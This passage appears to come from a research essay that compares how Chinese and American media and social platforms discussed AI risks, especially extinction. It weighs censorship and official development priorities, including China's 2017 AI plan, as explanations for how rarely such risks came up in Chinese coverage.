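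| Frame | Definition | Articles, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles | Share in 2020 | Peak share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | AI development is a race between governments, companies or others | 1,702 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | AI replaces human labour instead of assisting it | 688 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI raises productivity and creates enormous wealth | 670 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2018 |
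| Killer Robots | Weapons choose and attack targets without human supervision | 480 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2015 |

Only 3,207 articles, or 2.6%, used any of the frames. Most of the others advertised a product, reported company news or mentioned AI in passing.

The true figure is probably higher. When Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 articles by hand, they found six that the search should have caught. They considered this a small number, but if the same rate (2.4%) held for all the articles without a frame, the search missed about 2,900, nearly as many as it found.

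Competition was the most common frame, but it includes competition between companies, so its frequency doesn't necessarily mean that Americans were preoccupied with China. Google was the organisation that these articles mentioned most. The frame was identified by words such as "battle", "rivalry" and "competition" close to a mention of AI, so a start-up's claim to be better than its competitors could count. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, published 380 of the 1,702 articles.

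"Killer Robots" is defined in terms of weapons, but it also includes some articles about extinction. The search terms include "existential risk", "threat to humanity" and "human control", so an article about superintelligence could count if it used one of these phrases. The articles mentioned Musk more often than any other person and the Department of Defense more often than any other part of the American government, which suggests a mixture of the two subjects. Even if all 480 articles had been about extinction, they would have made up only 0.4% of the total. The real share could be higher, because the search would miss warnings that used other words.

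As a share of AI articles, the Killer Robots frame was almost as common as Competition in 2015 but the least common of the four frames by 2020. On Zhihu, science-fiction fears were also most common before 2018. If interest in dangerous machines faded in both countries as AI became ordinary business news, the decline on Zhihu may not need an explanation specific to China. But the resemblance is loose, because Imbrie and colleagues connect the American peak with a campaign against autonomous weapons.

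Although the share of Killer Robots articles fell, their number did not. There were 96 in 2020, compared with an average of 53 a year over the whole period. Part of the increase may be artificial, because some outlets appear in the database only in 2020.

### The outlet matters as much as the country

Press-release services supplied more than 40% of the AI articles in the collection, and the *New York Times* about 3%. Yet it published a quarter of the Killer Robots articles (121 of 480). Roughly 3% of the *New York Times*'s AI articles used this frame, compared with less than 0.1% of PR Newswire's. Killer Robots was the most common of the four frames in the *New York Times*, ahead of Competition (105 articles) and World Without Work (79).

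These two sources differ by a factor of about 40, even though they come from the same country. Comparing the *New York Times* with WeChat articles written by technology companies could therefore produce a large difference between the United States and China, and comparing American press releases with Zhihu could reverse it. The collection also leaves out the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and including them might have raised the American figures.

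### What American newspapers worried about

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) used five daily newspapers to avoid press releases: the *New York Times*, *USA Today*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Post*. The researchers searched for "artificial intelligence" in articles from January 2009 to September 2018, and coders read a sample of 399. At least three-fifths of the articles from which the sample was drawn were in the *New York Times*.

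Business and the economy was the main topic of 143 articles, science and technology of 96, and politics of 49. Another 34, or 8.5%, were mainly about threats, a much larger share than Killer Robots had in the bigger collection. Unlike Killer Robots, the threat topic peaked in 2018. But a "threat" need not be a threat to humanity, and the category seems to have been vague, since the coders recorded neither a risk nor a benefit in four of the 34 articles.

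Benefits appeared in 211 articles (52.9%) and risks in 190 (47.6%). The gap may be even smaller, because a more detailed table in the same paper implies 195 and 188. American newspapers were fairly balanced on this measure, whereas Zeng and colleagues found strongly positive coverage in China. However, the American figures count an article with one benefit and one risk in both totals, while a ratio of positive to negative words also depends on how enthusiastic the rest of the article is.

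The newspapers most often mentioned the technology's shortcomings, job loss and privacy as risks. When they did mention a threat to human existence or AI that nobody could stop, they were relatively vague. Outsiders often describe Chinese discussion of AI in much the same way.

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) comes closest to counting mentions of loss of control. Fast and Horvitz collected more than 8,000 paragraphs that the *New York Times* had published about AI and robots since 1986, and paid three people to label each one. One category was loss of control, with the example of Skynet, the computer system that turns on people in the *Terminator* films. Loss of control came up 231 times in 30 years, in fewer than 3% of the paragraphs.

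Even 231 may be too many, because a single vote out of three was enough to apply a label. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule for military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labelled paragraphs were mislabelled. But they put the idea that a "singularity" might replace or kill people in a separate category, so the 231 do not include every warning about extinction.

By the mid-2010s, the share of AI articles in the *New York Times* that mentioned loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s, and concern about jobs had also increased sharply. An article could have both labels, so a rise in one did not automatically lower the other. Still, if talk of unemployment crowded out talk of runaway machines, one would not expect both to grow together. Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in concern about loss of control on Reddit, an American discussion site, between 2010 and 2015. Their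 data end in 2016, so they overlap with only about the first two years of the Chinese material.

For later years, Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to sort 3,098 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, published between January 2010 and May 2021. About 55% mentioned at least one of four risks:

- Bias and discrimination: 30%
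- Surveillance and loss of privacy: 24%
- Cybercrime and cyberwar: 20%
- False information: 9%

Nguyen and Hekman chose these four risks in advance and did not include extinction, so the figures show how common other worries were but not how common that one was. The software also sorted each article into one of 14 frames, without a preset list of subjects. Rivalry with China and other international competition accounted for 112 articles, autonomous weapons for 110 and the automation of work for 93, or between 3% and 4% each. No separate frame for extinction emerged. The largest frame, with 691 articles, was a mixture called "Robots in Culture", and fears of a machine uprising could easily be hidden among its stories about novels and television.

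Two other studies of American newspapers also point to everyday concerns. Celik's *Media’s Approach to Artificial Intelligence* examined 166 articles from 2014 to 2023 and found that the negative ones focused on ethical problems such as privacy and surveillance. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading dailies, found more emphasis on current effects than on speculative futures.

### Weibo and Twitter

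Liu and colleagues used the same method on Chinese and American posts about conversational agents. Legal and ethical issues, including AI rebellion, made up 1.4% of the Weibo posts and 0.05% of the tweets, which seems to contradict the common view.

The posts date from 20 July 2017, when the 2017 plan was released, to 30 January 2023. The last two months came after the release of ChatGPT, and "chatgpt" was one of the search terms, so some of the posts belong to the next period.

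A more serious problem is that the category combines rebellion with privacy and patents. Its examples include a lawsuit over Siri's recordings and a warning that faulty code might turn AI girlfriends against their owners. Another example is an accusation that Cortana, Microsoft's assistant, is plotting "our oppression". This looks like a joke about *Halo*, a video game with an AI character of the same name. If most of the Weibo posts were about lawsuits, Chinese users could have written about rebellion less often than Americans did.

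The percentages also leave out every post that the software couldn't assign to a topic, which was more than half in both countries. The remaining shares correspond to roughly 1,050 Weibo posts and 180 tweets. Liu and colleagues ran the software separately on each platform and then grouped the topics by hand, so a small theme might have formed its own topic on Weibo but been absorbed into a larger one on Twitter.

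Differences in how people used the products explain only a little of the gap. Requests to play a song, set an alarm or do some other task made up 44.2% of the tweets and 10.9% of the Weibo posts, which reduced the share of other topics more on Twitter. Without these requests, the shares would be about 0.09% on Twitter and 1.6% on Weibo, and the Weibo share would still be around 18 times as large.

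Even a perfect count of these posts about conversational agents would be a poor guide to discussion of AI in general. Someone who fears superintelligence has little reason to mention Siri, and Jiang Xiaoyuan's argument about raising a tiger does not depend on any voice assistant. Conversational agents are also more likely to raise worries about privacy, because they record people at home, than about mass unemployment or the balance of power between countries.

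### What the comparison allows

American newspapers also wrote mostly about business and technology, and when they discussed risks, they gave more attention to jobs, privacy and bias than to loss of control. Practical worries were more common than existential ones in both countries, so the pattern in China does not seem to need an explanation specific to China.

The size of the difference between the two countries might still need explaining. If 1% of American articles discussed existential risk and 0.2% of Chinese articles did, the subject would be minor in both countries but five times as common in the United States. The available figures are too rough to detect a gap like that. The American figures range from 0.4% for Killer Robots to 8.5% for threats, and neither category is the same as existential risk. The Chinese studies also use categories that do not match existential risk, such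 as "humanity" and "threats to human agency".

None of these studies applies a single coding scheme for existential risk to general AI coverage in both countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares the AI risks that news outlets cover in six countries, including the United States, India and South Africa, but not China. Language need not prevent a comparison, since Liu and colleagues worked with both Chinese and English. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026), a review of earlier research, lists another comparison of Chinese and American reporting, by Nguyen and Hekman.

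A fair test would match the sources as well as the categories. Researchers could compare Reddit with Zhihu, American press releases with Chinese companies' WeChat accounts, and American commercial newspapers with Chinese ones. They would need to cover the same years and give extinction and loss of control their own labels. If these topics made up a larger share of the American material in every pair, a cause specific to China would become more plausible, though the comparison would not identify that cause.

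## Censorship as the explanation

Censorship is the most obvious possible cause that applied in China and not in the United States. But it can only explain why existential risk was a minor subject if three things are true:

1. Officials or platforms regarded talk of AI catastrophe as unwelcome.
2. They removed it, or authors avoided it because they expected trouble.
3. Without this, people would have published markedly more of it.

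The third premise is necessary because censors could delete one in ten articles about superintelligence and leave the subject almost as common as before.

The first premise has some support. The government wanted the public to welcome AI, and some platforms had a commercial interest in it. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) explains that Chinese websites do much of the censoring themselves. A single site may employ up to 1,000 censors, and the government can fine or close sites that fail to comply. Tencent, which owns WeChat and also develops AI, therefore had a motive and the means to remove frightening articles. Yet Tencent's research institute was the largest single source of the WeChat articles on AI ethics that Mao and Shi‑Kupfer read.

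Fang Binxing's 2020 warning that AI might bring disaster to humanity is even harder to reconcile with censorship. King and colleagues describe him as the architect of the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites in China. He would probably have known if the authorities considered such warnings unacceptable.

### Deletion, instructions and self-censorship

Deletion means that a platform or an official removes a text after publication, leaving a missing page. In 2011 such pages often carried a notice that the site did not exist or was under investigation, sometimes with pictures of Jingjing and Chacha, the cartoon mascots of the internet police. The text survives only if somebody copied it in time.

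Chinese officials tell editors what to leave out or how to cover a story. Evidence of these instructions may include a leaked document or many outlets suddenly going silent together. China Digital Times, a website based in the United States, publishes leaked instructions and checks them against what Chinese media then print. It warns that the published wording may be inexact because officials sometimes give orders orally, and that the date may be that of the leak rather than the instruction.

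Self-censorship means that authors drop or soften a subject because they fear the consequences. Researchers cannot detect it in a collection of articles, because the missing text was never written. Evidence has to come from the authors, for example through interviews, anonymous surveys, or a comparison of what they publish in China and abroad.

Platforms can also automatically block posts containing a banned word. Users get around this with substitutes. For example, they write "river crab" (*hexie*), which sounds similar to the word for "harmony", an official slogan that people use to refer to censorship. If platforms had blocked the word for superintelligence, users would probably have invented a substitute for that too.

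### What censors deleted

King and colleagues wrote software that copied posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, usually before censors had read them, and then checked repeatedly whether each post was still there. They chose 85 topics, from a popular video game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, collected 3.7 million posts, and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors deleted about 13% of posts on average, and the vast majority of deletions came within a day.

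Sensitive topics had only slightly higher deletion rates than harmless ones: 24% for those the researchers had rated highly sensitive, 17% for the middle group and 16% for the least sensitive. What mattered much more was the type of event that people were discussing. King and colleagues found 87 sudden surges in posting and identified the event behind each. They then calculated how much deletion rose:

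extra deletion = share deleted during the surge − share deleted at other times on the same topic

Deletion rates were on average 27 percentage points higher during events with "collective action potential". These events involved offline protests or crowds, people who had organised them before, or nationalist feeling that had led to protest before. Deletion rates were on average 1 point lower during events about government policies and 4 points lower during other news. Posts about pornography and posts criticising the censors had high deletion rates all the time.

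During three events of this kind, including protests in Inner Mongolia, censors deleted about 80% of posts, whether they supported or criticised the state. On the one-child policy, corruption and food prices, they deleted about 10%, again regardless of which side a post took. For example, they left up a blog post that called the one-child policy the brutal policy that farmers hated most.

The posts about environmental dangers are the closest comparison to posts about AI catastrophe. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province. The rumour had nothing to do with the Chinese state, but censors deleted many of the posts about it. News that China was suspending its own nuclear programme was among the events with the least extra deletion. Censors also deleted few posts about new official rules on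 lead, but many about villagers who gathered at a battery factory because lead had poisoned their children.

King, Pan and Roberts (2014) ran an experiment for *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* because observation alone cannot show what would have happened to a different post on the same site. Assistants opened 200 accounts at 100 sites and wrote 1,200 different posts, according to a summary, also titled *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, from PDEL, a research lab at the University of California, San Diego. The researchers assigned types of post to accounts at random and recorded which posts disappeared. They also set up their own social media site and contracted with Chinese firms to learn from the inside how censorship worked. The result, as summarised in Harvard University's *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship*, was the same as before. Sites routinely published criticism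 of leaders and policies, but were much more likely to censor posts with collective action potential.

The 2013 study covers blogs and forums but not short posts like those on Weibo, and its data come from 2011, before Xi Jinping became party leader. *Scrutinizing algorithms*, the study of critical journalism on AI, notes that media policy has since become much stricter. Sites may therefore have tolerated less criticism in 2017 or 2020 than these figures suggest.

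### Fear, friction and flooding

Deletion is only part of the system. Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, later wrote a book about the rest of it, and New Books Network's *Margaret E. Roberts, "Censored"* gives her three categories:

- Fear: the state threatens punishment to deter people from spreading or seeking information.
- Friction: the state makes information cost more time or money to reach.
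- Flooding: the state publishes other material to distract people or dilute what they see.

In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020), Roberts says the state uses fear particularly against journalists and prominent social media users, to encourage self-censorship. For everyone else, it relies more on friction and flooding. She told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* that these methods redirect people without making the censorship obvious.

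Friction could distort counts of articles as well as reading habits. One of Roberts's examples is search engines that omit some results. Researchers such as Mao and Shi‑Kupfer could therefore miss an article that is still online.

### What the research predicts for AI

If the pattern from 2011 held, an essay on whether superintelligence will destroy humanity should have been fairly safe from censorship, because it names no factory or official and gives readers no place to gather. The salt rumour suggests that censors would probably have stepped in if fear of AI had sent crowds into the shops.

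Talk of layoffs was riskier. A general article about robots and employment resembles one about food prices, but a post about dismissed workers gathered at a factory gate resembles the ones about lead poisoning. The risk of complaining about surveillance would also have depended on the target. Criticism of a company's cameras should have survived, but criticism of software that filters people's posts would have counted as criticism of the censors.

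On this theory, censors would have deleted more posts about jobs and surveillance than about extinction. That would have made extinction look more common relative to the other two topics, but censorship can be the explanation only if it made extinction look less common.

The amount of deletion matters as well. Let s be the share of all the AI articles written that discuss existential risk. Censors delete a proportion d of those articles and a proportion e of the others. Among the surviving articles, the share is:

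observed share = s(1 − d) / [s(1 − d) + (1 − s)(1 − e)]

Suppose the true share is 1% and censors delete 13% of the other articles, the average rate in 2011.

| Existential-risk articles deleted | Observed share |
|---|---|
| 10% (as for posts on food prices) | 1.03% |
| 57% | 0.50% |
| 80% (as for posts on protests) | 0.23% |

Censors would have had to delete more than half of the articles on the subject to halve the share. To reduce it to a quarter, they would have had to delete philosophers' essays about machines about as heavily as they deleted writing about riots. Deletion at the ordinary rate would hardly change the share, though self-censorship could add to the effect.

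### Why the Ke Jie match was not shown live

The best-known act of censorship connected with AI is the ban on live coverage of Ke Jie's match against AlphaGo in May 2017. It initially seems to support the first premise.

The leaked notice, quoted by IBTimes UK, required every website to withdraw any live stream it had announced. Three Chinese journalists told Quartz that their organisations had received the ban orally. A streaming company in Shanghai had already sent staff to the venue and had to recall them when the ban reached it on 19 May, four days before the first game. Few companies would have made such plans if AI had been a forbidden subject.

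The orders to journalists suggest that the censors objected to Google. One journalist said that his publication could not mention Google at all, and another said that they could name the company but not write about its products. Google had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after refusing to cooperate with censors, and the match was a large advertisement for it in China. The year before, Chinese viewers had been able to watch live as AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The machine was just as superhuman then, but the match took place in South Korea and the loser was not Chinese.

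That suggests officials may also have wanted to avoid showing a national champion losing live. None of them explained the ban, so any motive is an inference. They were wary of live coverage in general. *China censors coverage of U.S. elections, says 'can cope' with Trump* reports that regulators had made Tencent, Sohu and NetEase take down live streams of the American election in November 2016. A leaked order in China Digital Times' *Minitrue* prohibited live coverage of Donald Trump's inauguration two months later. An official circular translated in CECC's *Circular Regarding Correctly Administering Radio and Television Live Broadcast Reports* required radio and television stations to seek approval before broadcasting major events live, and warned that slight carelessness would cause problems.

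The ban also didn't stop people from discussing the result. A Reuters report in Fortune (2017) found that local news outlets and social media covered the match widely, and The China Project's *The Communist Youth League will help you find love* (2017) listed Ke's defeat among the week's most discussed topics on Chinese platforms. The ban itself drew complaints. In *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017), one Weibo user asks whether politics has become so dangerous that the media can't cover something the public cares about. APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes how friction fails when censorship is sudden and visible, because people go looking for what it hides. Blocking the live video while letting everyone read the result would have done little to keep people from worrying about superhuman machines.

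### Superintelligence in 2015, and smog

Many posts about superintelligence stayed online for years. Mao and Shi‑Kupfer's collection, which runs to the end of 2020, still included a 2014 post about moving from carbon to silicon, one from 2015 about AI surpassing humanity and one from 2017 about AI "overtaking" people. Since censors in 2011 usually acted within a day, these posts had probably already passed any review they would get. Their survival does not show how many similar posts disappeared, but it makes a blanket ban very unlikely.

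According to China Digital Times' *Minitrue* (2015), Shanghai's propaganda department passed on a central order in early March 2015 to clamp down on *Under the Dome*, an online documentary about air pollution, shortly before China's annual legislative meetings. But only weeks later, in April, the major Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* reported Jiang Xiaoyuan's warnings about AI, including the danger of machines escaping control.

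This fits the research on deletion. Millions of people were breathing the smog, and some lived near factories they could protest against, whereas Jiang's readers had no similar target and could do little more than worry or write to the newspaper. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and an editor who accepted an article by a well-known historian of science might have refused similar articles by unknown writers.

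### What 23 investigations were free to criticise

Censorship may have influenced whom authors blamed more than whether they sounded alarmed. *Scrutinizing algorithms* examines 23 Chinese investigations of algorithms published on WeChat between January 2019 and May 2023. The researchers chose 11 from the first 30 pages of a Sogou search for "algorithm" and "AI", which returned more than 45,000 results, and found the other 12 through the accounts that had published those 11.

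The articles often described algorithms in dystopian terms, as "invading" people's lives, "taking control" of work and even "ruling" parts of society, and complained that people were losing the power to decide for themselves. In one investigation, a reporter ordered the same taxi ride on iPhones and Android phones and found that the price differed in 5 of 12 tests, usually by no more than half a yuan. The reporter presented such pricing as part of a wider pattern of apps exploiting their customers.

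But the articles nearly always targeted companies. They barely examined how the state used AI, and they tended to present officials as protectors of the public. One article praised new rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, and reported that popular apps had since added buttons for turning off personalised content.

A warning that Alibaba or Tencent might lose control of its software would have fitted this pattern easily, especially if it ended with an appeal for regulation, but it would have been much harder to publish a warning that the government's own plan to lead the world in AI endangered humanity. The first premise is quite plausible if it is limited to warnings of the second kind. It could then explain why certain arguments about extinction were missing, such as a case for abandoning the 2017 plan, but not why the whole subject was rare.

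Extinction is also an unlikely subject for investigative reporters, who need victims and documents. Three of the headlines are clearly about AI taking people's work, all from 2023. None of the 14 headlines from 2022 or earlier is about job loss. Anyone who took the absence of extinction from these articles as a sign of censorship would have to treat the earlier absence of job loss from the headlines the same way.

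### What surviving articles cannot show

Defenders of the censorship explanation can fairly reply to most of this evidence that researchers who search for articles years later find only the ones that survived. Researchers can't tell from those articles how much the censors removed. The posts Mao and Shi‑Kupfer counted had already passed the censors, and so had the 23 investigations, which were also easy to find because WeChat's search ranked them highly or popular accounts had published them.

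Enough warnings about superintelligence survive in newspapers, journals, WeChat articles and Zhihu answers to rule out that censors deleted nearly all of them, but not to rule out that they deleted half.

Self-censorship is harder to exclude. King and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses it, and think that fear of punishment may hide the discussions that matter most to the government. In Roberts's account, fear affects journalists and prominent users, who could have brought discussion of existential risk to a large audience. A researcher at a state university might also have decided that criticising a national priority would hurt their career, without receiving an order or having an article deleted.

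However, authors usually learn what to avoid from visible signals such as a colleague's punishment, a deleted article or an editor's warning. Such signals were plentiful for protests and the censors themselves. The cases above include none about superintelligence, and academics who wrote about it, including Jiang and Feng Xiang, continued to appear in a major newspaper. This does not rule out self-censorship, because vague rules can make people more cautious than clear ones.

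Discussion of AI safety grew rapidly in early 2023 without any obvious relaxation of censorship, which counts somewhat against the censorship explanation. If fear of the authorities had been the main obstacle, a new American chatbot should not have removed it. But officials may have signalled that the subject was now acceptable, in which case authors had been waiting for permission. Comparing the dates of official statements and independent articles from early 2023 could help to show whether authors were responding to the chatbot or to official signals.

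### Searching the archives of deleted posts

Archives made at the time would avoid much of the survivorship problem. Weiboscope and WeChatscope, two projects at the University of Hong Kong, copied posts from selected Weibo and WeChat accounts and recorded which posts later disappeared. It is unclear whether anyone has searched these archives for terms such as "superintelligence", "AI threat theory" or "loss of control".

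To test whether deletion explains the scarcity of posts about AI catastrophe, researchers could compare the deletion rate for those posts with the rates for other posts about AI and for posts on unrelated subjects, all from the same accounts. If the first rate were far higher than the others, deletion would be a serious explanation, and researchers could estimate how many posts about AI catastrophe had existed. If the three rates were similar, deletion would explain almost nothing. If the archives contained hardly any posts about AI catastrophe, deleted or not, the likely causes would be self-censorship, automatic blocking or a lack of interest.

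Even a small number of posts would help. If an archive held 30 posts about AI catastrophe and censors had deleted three, the deletion rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%. The interval is wide but would exclude the 80% that King and colleagues found for protests. Researchers would have to set aside posts that users had deleted themselves, and the result would apply only to the accounts the archive followed.

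China Digital Times collects leaked orders to editors, so searching it could help test the first premise. A leaked instruction to stop writing about dangerous AI would be strong evidence for that premise. The Ke Jie notice is not such an instruction, since it only restricted coverage of one match. Finding no such instruction would be weaker evidence against the premise, because the site can publish only what somebody leaks.

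## Official development priorities as the explanation

In the last section of its 2017 plan, the State Council openly directed traditional and new media to spread news of achievements in AI quickly, so that the "healthy development" of AI would become a consensus across society. There may be no leaked orders to stop writing about dangerous AI.

A second explanation of why existential risk was a minor subject starts from this order. In this account, the state made AI a development goal, and newspapers and companies repeated its themes. Articles about growth and new products left little room for other subjects, so warnings about superintelligence could be rare without anyone forbidding them.

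Promoting AI can reduce the share of AI articles that contain warnings without reducing the number of warnings, as censorship does. Publishers could halve that share by doubling the number of AI articles without adding new warnings. Promotion is therefore easier than censorship to reconcile with Jiang Xiaoyuan's appearances in *Wenhui Bao* and with the posts about superintelligence that stayed online for years.

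The two explanations overlap. A newspaper has limited space, so an editor who adds a story about a new chip may drop an essay about runaway machines, and readers then miss the essay just as they would if a censor had removed it. Roberts treats flooding as part of censorship, but officials who promoted AI in 2017 may never have thought about superintelligence, let alone tried to distract people from it.

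### What the plan asked for

Officials were already promoting AI in 2016, when they issued a three-year plan to create "new momentum for economic development", available in English as CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The 2017 plan was more ambitious. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives these targets:

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) | Rules |
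|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion | First ethical norms and policies in some areas |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion | First laws, and the capacity to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | World-leading, with China as the primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion | More complete laws, norms and policies |

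The economic targets are numerical, unlike those for law and ethics, so an official whose career depended on results would have known to put the economic targets first. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued a further plan with concrete metrics for the years through 2020, which DigiChina's *Translation* includes in full.

The State Council wrote in its plan that AI had become "a new focus of international competition" and that China should build a first-mover advantage. It also admitted that China was behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It referred to "major developed countries" without naming the United States. How much the plan sounds like a race depends partly on the translation. DigiChina translated the goal for 2030 as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center", while China Daily's *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà)* (2017) has "one of the major" centres.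 The Chinese phrase has no article and allows both readings.

The State Council also wanted to promote AI outside the news, through courses in primary and secondary schools, competitions, exhibition halls, and scientists who would explain AI to the public. It asked for "timely public opinion guidance" in response to the social, ethical and legal challenges that AI might bring. Officials evidently expected some public debate about AI's problems and hoped to steer it. The plan contains no instruction to delete articles or avoid a subject, though a cautious editor might have decided that frightening stories were unwelcome.

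### The official list of risks

The plan's main list of risks covers changes to employment, effects on law and social ethics, violations of privacy, challenges to the norms of international relations, "and other problems". DigiChina's English translation has "legal and social theories" where the Chinese text has "law and social ethics", so its readers could miss the mention of ethics. The Chinese words for ethics (*lunli*, 伦理) and theory (*lilun*, 理论) are easy to confuse.

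In a later passage on supervision, the State Council made employment the near-term focus and social ethics the long-term one. The Chinese words for loss of control (失控), extinction (灭绝) and existential risk (生存风险) do not appear in the plan. The official list therefore matches the common view of Chinese discussion quite well.

The State Council's plan also called for more research on major international problems such as "robot alienation" (机器人异化). *Yihua* (异化) is the Marxist term for people's own creations coming to dominate them, so the phrase could refer to machines turning against their makers. But the plan uses the phrase only once, in a sentence about global governance, and does not define it.

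The other passage sets a research goal of "hybrid enhanced intelligence" that learns and thinks at or above roughly the human level. This is not quite superintelligence, because "hybrid" means that people and machines work together. The plan also includes research on mathematical models of general AI. Its drafters took very capable machines seriously enough to fund research on them, but listed no specific danger from them.

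Officials had listed jobs, privacy and ethics, but not extinction. Zeng and colleagues still found no prevalent socio-ethical topic in *People's Daily*, so being listed does not seem to have secured regular coverage. The omission of extinction may therefore have had little effect on its coverage, and should not be taken as the reason the press ignored it. The newspaper seems to have followed the instruction to publicise achievements more closely than the warning about risks.

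### What "controllable" meant

The State Council wanted to ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". Here "controllable" describes the development of AI, which suggests officials directing an industry more than engineers stopping a machine. The plan uses a similar phrase, "secure and controllable", for AI applications, next to the aim of occupying the "commanding heights" of technology. It uses the phrase again in a passage that begins with national security and the protection of secrets.

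All this supports Sheehan's view that party leaders meant national security and China's own control over the technology. However, the passage on supervision also mentions the complexity, uncertainty and interpretability of AI systems, and proposes testing them. Some drafters may have had unreliable machines in mind too, but the plan never describes a system that people cannot correct or stop.

### The Politburo session of October 2018

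On 31 October 2018, Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. Leaders use these sessions to hear from an expert and to signal their priorities to lower officials, as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) explains in its introduction to the Xinhua news agency's official account.

Most of that account is about growth and competition. Xi called AI a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global science and technology. He wanted it in manufacturing, schools, hospitals, transport and policing, and wanted the core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". Only two sentences near the end deal with problems. In one, Xi called for analyzing and preventing potential risks, to protect the people's interests and national security and to keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". In the other, he called for research on legal, ethical and social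 issues. The state-run China Daily chose the economic theme for its headline, *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (Cao, 2018).

The expert at the session was Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the committee advising on the 2017 plan. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the risks of general AI. According to Sheehan, the paper describes a system that keeps improving itself until it far surpasses human abilities, and concludes that without sufficient countermeasures the result "will inevitably be catastrophic".

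Gao's paper is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this explanation, that the priority given to development made catastrophe unmentionable. If that were true, a scientist so close to the leadership would have had good reason to keep quiet. The paper doesn't rule out a milder version, because the headlines about economic growth reached far more people than a technical paper does.

### Why WeChat resembled the party newspaper

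The best evidence that official themes spread beyond official media is that WeChat and *People's Daily* were similarly optimistic and similarly focused on the economy. State outlets certainly repeated official phrases. Two days after the plan came out, Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) quoted a vice minister, Wang Zhigang, who called it a major step towards making China a global leader in science and technology. Three days later, China Daily used almost the same sentence without quotation marks in a short item explaining a Chinese term. Both articles were in English, so they show how state media reuse text, not what most Chinese readers saw.

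Shared press releases could also explain the similarity between WeChat and the newspaper, even if no official steered either of them, since companies and agencies were prominent on both. A company that announces a new product will send the same text to a newspaper and to its WeChat subscribers.

Companies also had their own reasons to be positive about AI. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) reports that in China's leading cities that summer, there were flashy AI conferences, medium-sized companies were showing off self-driving cars, and the Shanghai metro carried advertisements for English lessons taught by AI. American companies promoted themselves in much the same way without a State Council plan, judging by the many press releases in Imbrie and colleagues' collection.

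Commercial and official promotion are hard to separate in China, though. The plan offered AI companies tax incentives, public investment and access to government data, so a company that repeated its language might have been hoping for a subsidy. The state's priorities would still have influenced what the company said, but through incentives rather than instructions to editors.

The articles' dates could help distinguish official influence from commercial promotion. The articles Zeng and colleagues studied begin in 2015, more than two years before the plan. If WeChat articles were already as positive and as focused on the economy in 2015 as they were later, commercial promotion would be the better explanation. If they changed after July 2017, and company articles began to include phrases from the plan such as "new engine of economic development", official influence would be more likely. The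 AlphaGo matches of 2016 and 2017 would complicate the comparison.

### When the party newspaper attacked an algorithm

Official media criticised AI even while the state promoted it. On 6 July 2017, two days before the State Council completed its plan, *People's Daily* published a commentary by Lu Hong titled "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms". China Media Project (2017), a research group that follows Chinese journalism, translated it and reported that many readers took it as an attack on the news app Toutiao. *People's Daily* criticised Toutiao again that September.

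Lu complained that such apps used people's clicks to push low-quality content at them, and warned traditional media against becoming "slaves to algorithms and technology". He saw the danger as crude algorithms used in the wrong role, not clever ones that people could no longer control. He argued that AI had not matched the "non-linear thinking" peculiar to people, and that a click on a horrific story shows instinct rather than intelligence.

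The party's influence over what people read was at stake. David Bandurski, who directs China Media Project, suggested that apps like Toutiao let readers filter out the messages that officials wanted them to absorb. Laskai quotes a Chinese friend who liked Toutiao because it kept the "brainwashing media" out of his feed. The app had 120 million daily users. Newspapers also had a commercial grievance, since digital competition was hurting them and two well-known titles had recently closed.

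Toutiao responded by showing senior propaganda and internet officials a database that its software used to find and suppress rumours. Companies that worked on face and speech recognition had no such trouble. The government gave them data and contracts because their products helped it watch people.

The same concern shaped the rules for recommendation algorithms. A draft from August 2021 required the algorithms to "vigorously disseminate positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content that suits the party. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the draft also required companies to explain their algorithms and provide a remedy when these infringed on users' rights. The final text, in force from March 2022, lists socialist core values and national security among its purposes. *Exploring China's cyber sovereignty concept and artificial intelligence governance model* (Hung, 2025) likewise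 finds that earlier research connects China's approach to AI with controlling information and maintaining stability.

Official media therefore seem to have criticised AI when it threatened something the party already cared about. In 2017 a news app threatened the party's control of information, but superintelligence posed no problem that officials had to deal with that year. This explains the lack of official warnings about extinction more simply than a wish to protect the AI industry does, since the newspaper was willing to attack one of the country's most successful AI companies.

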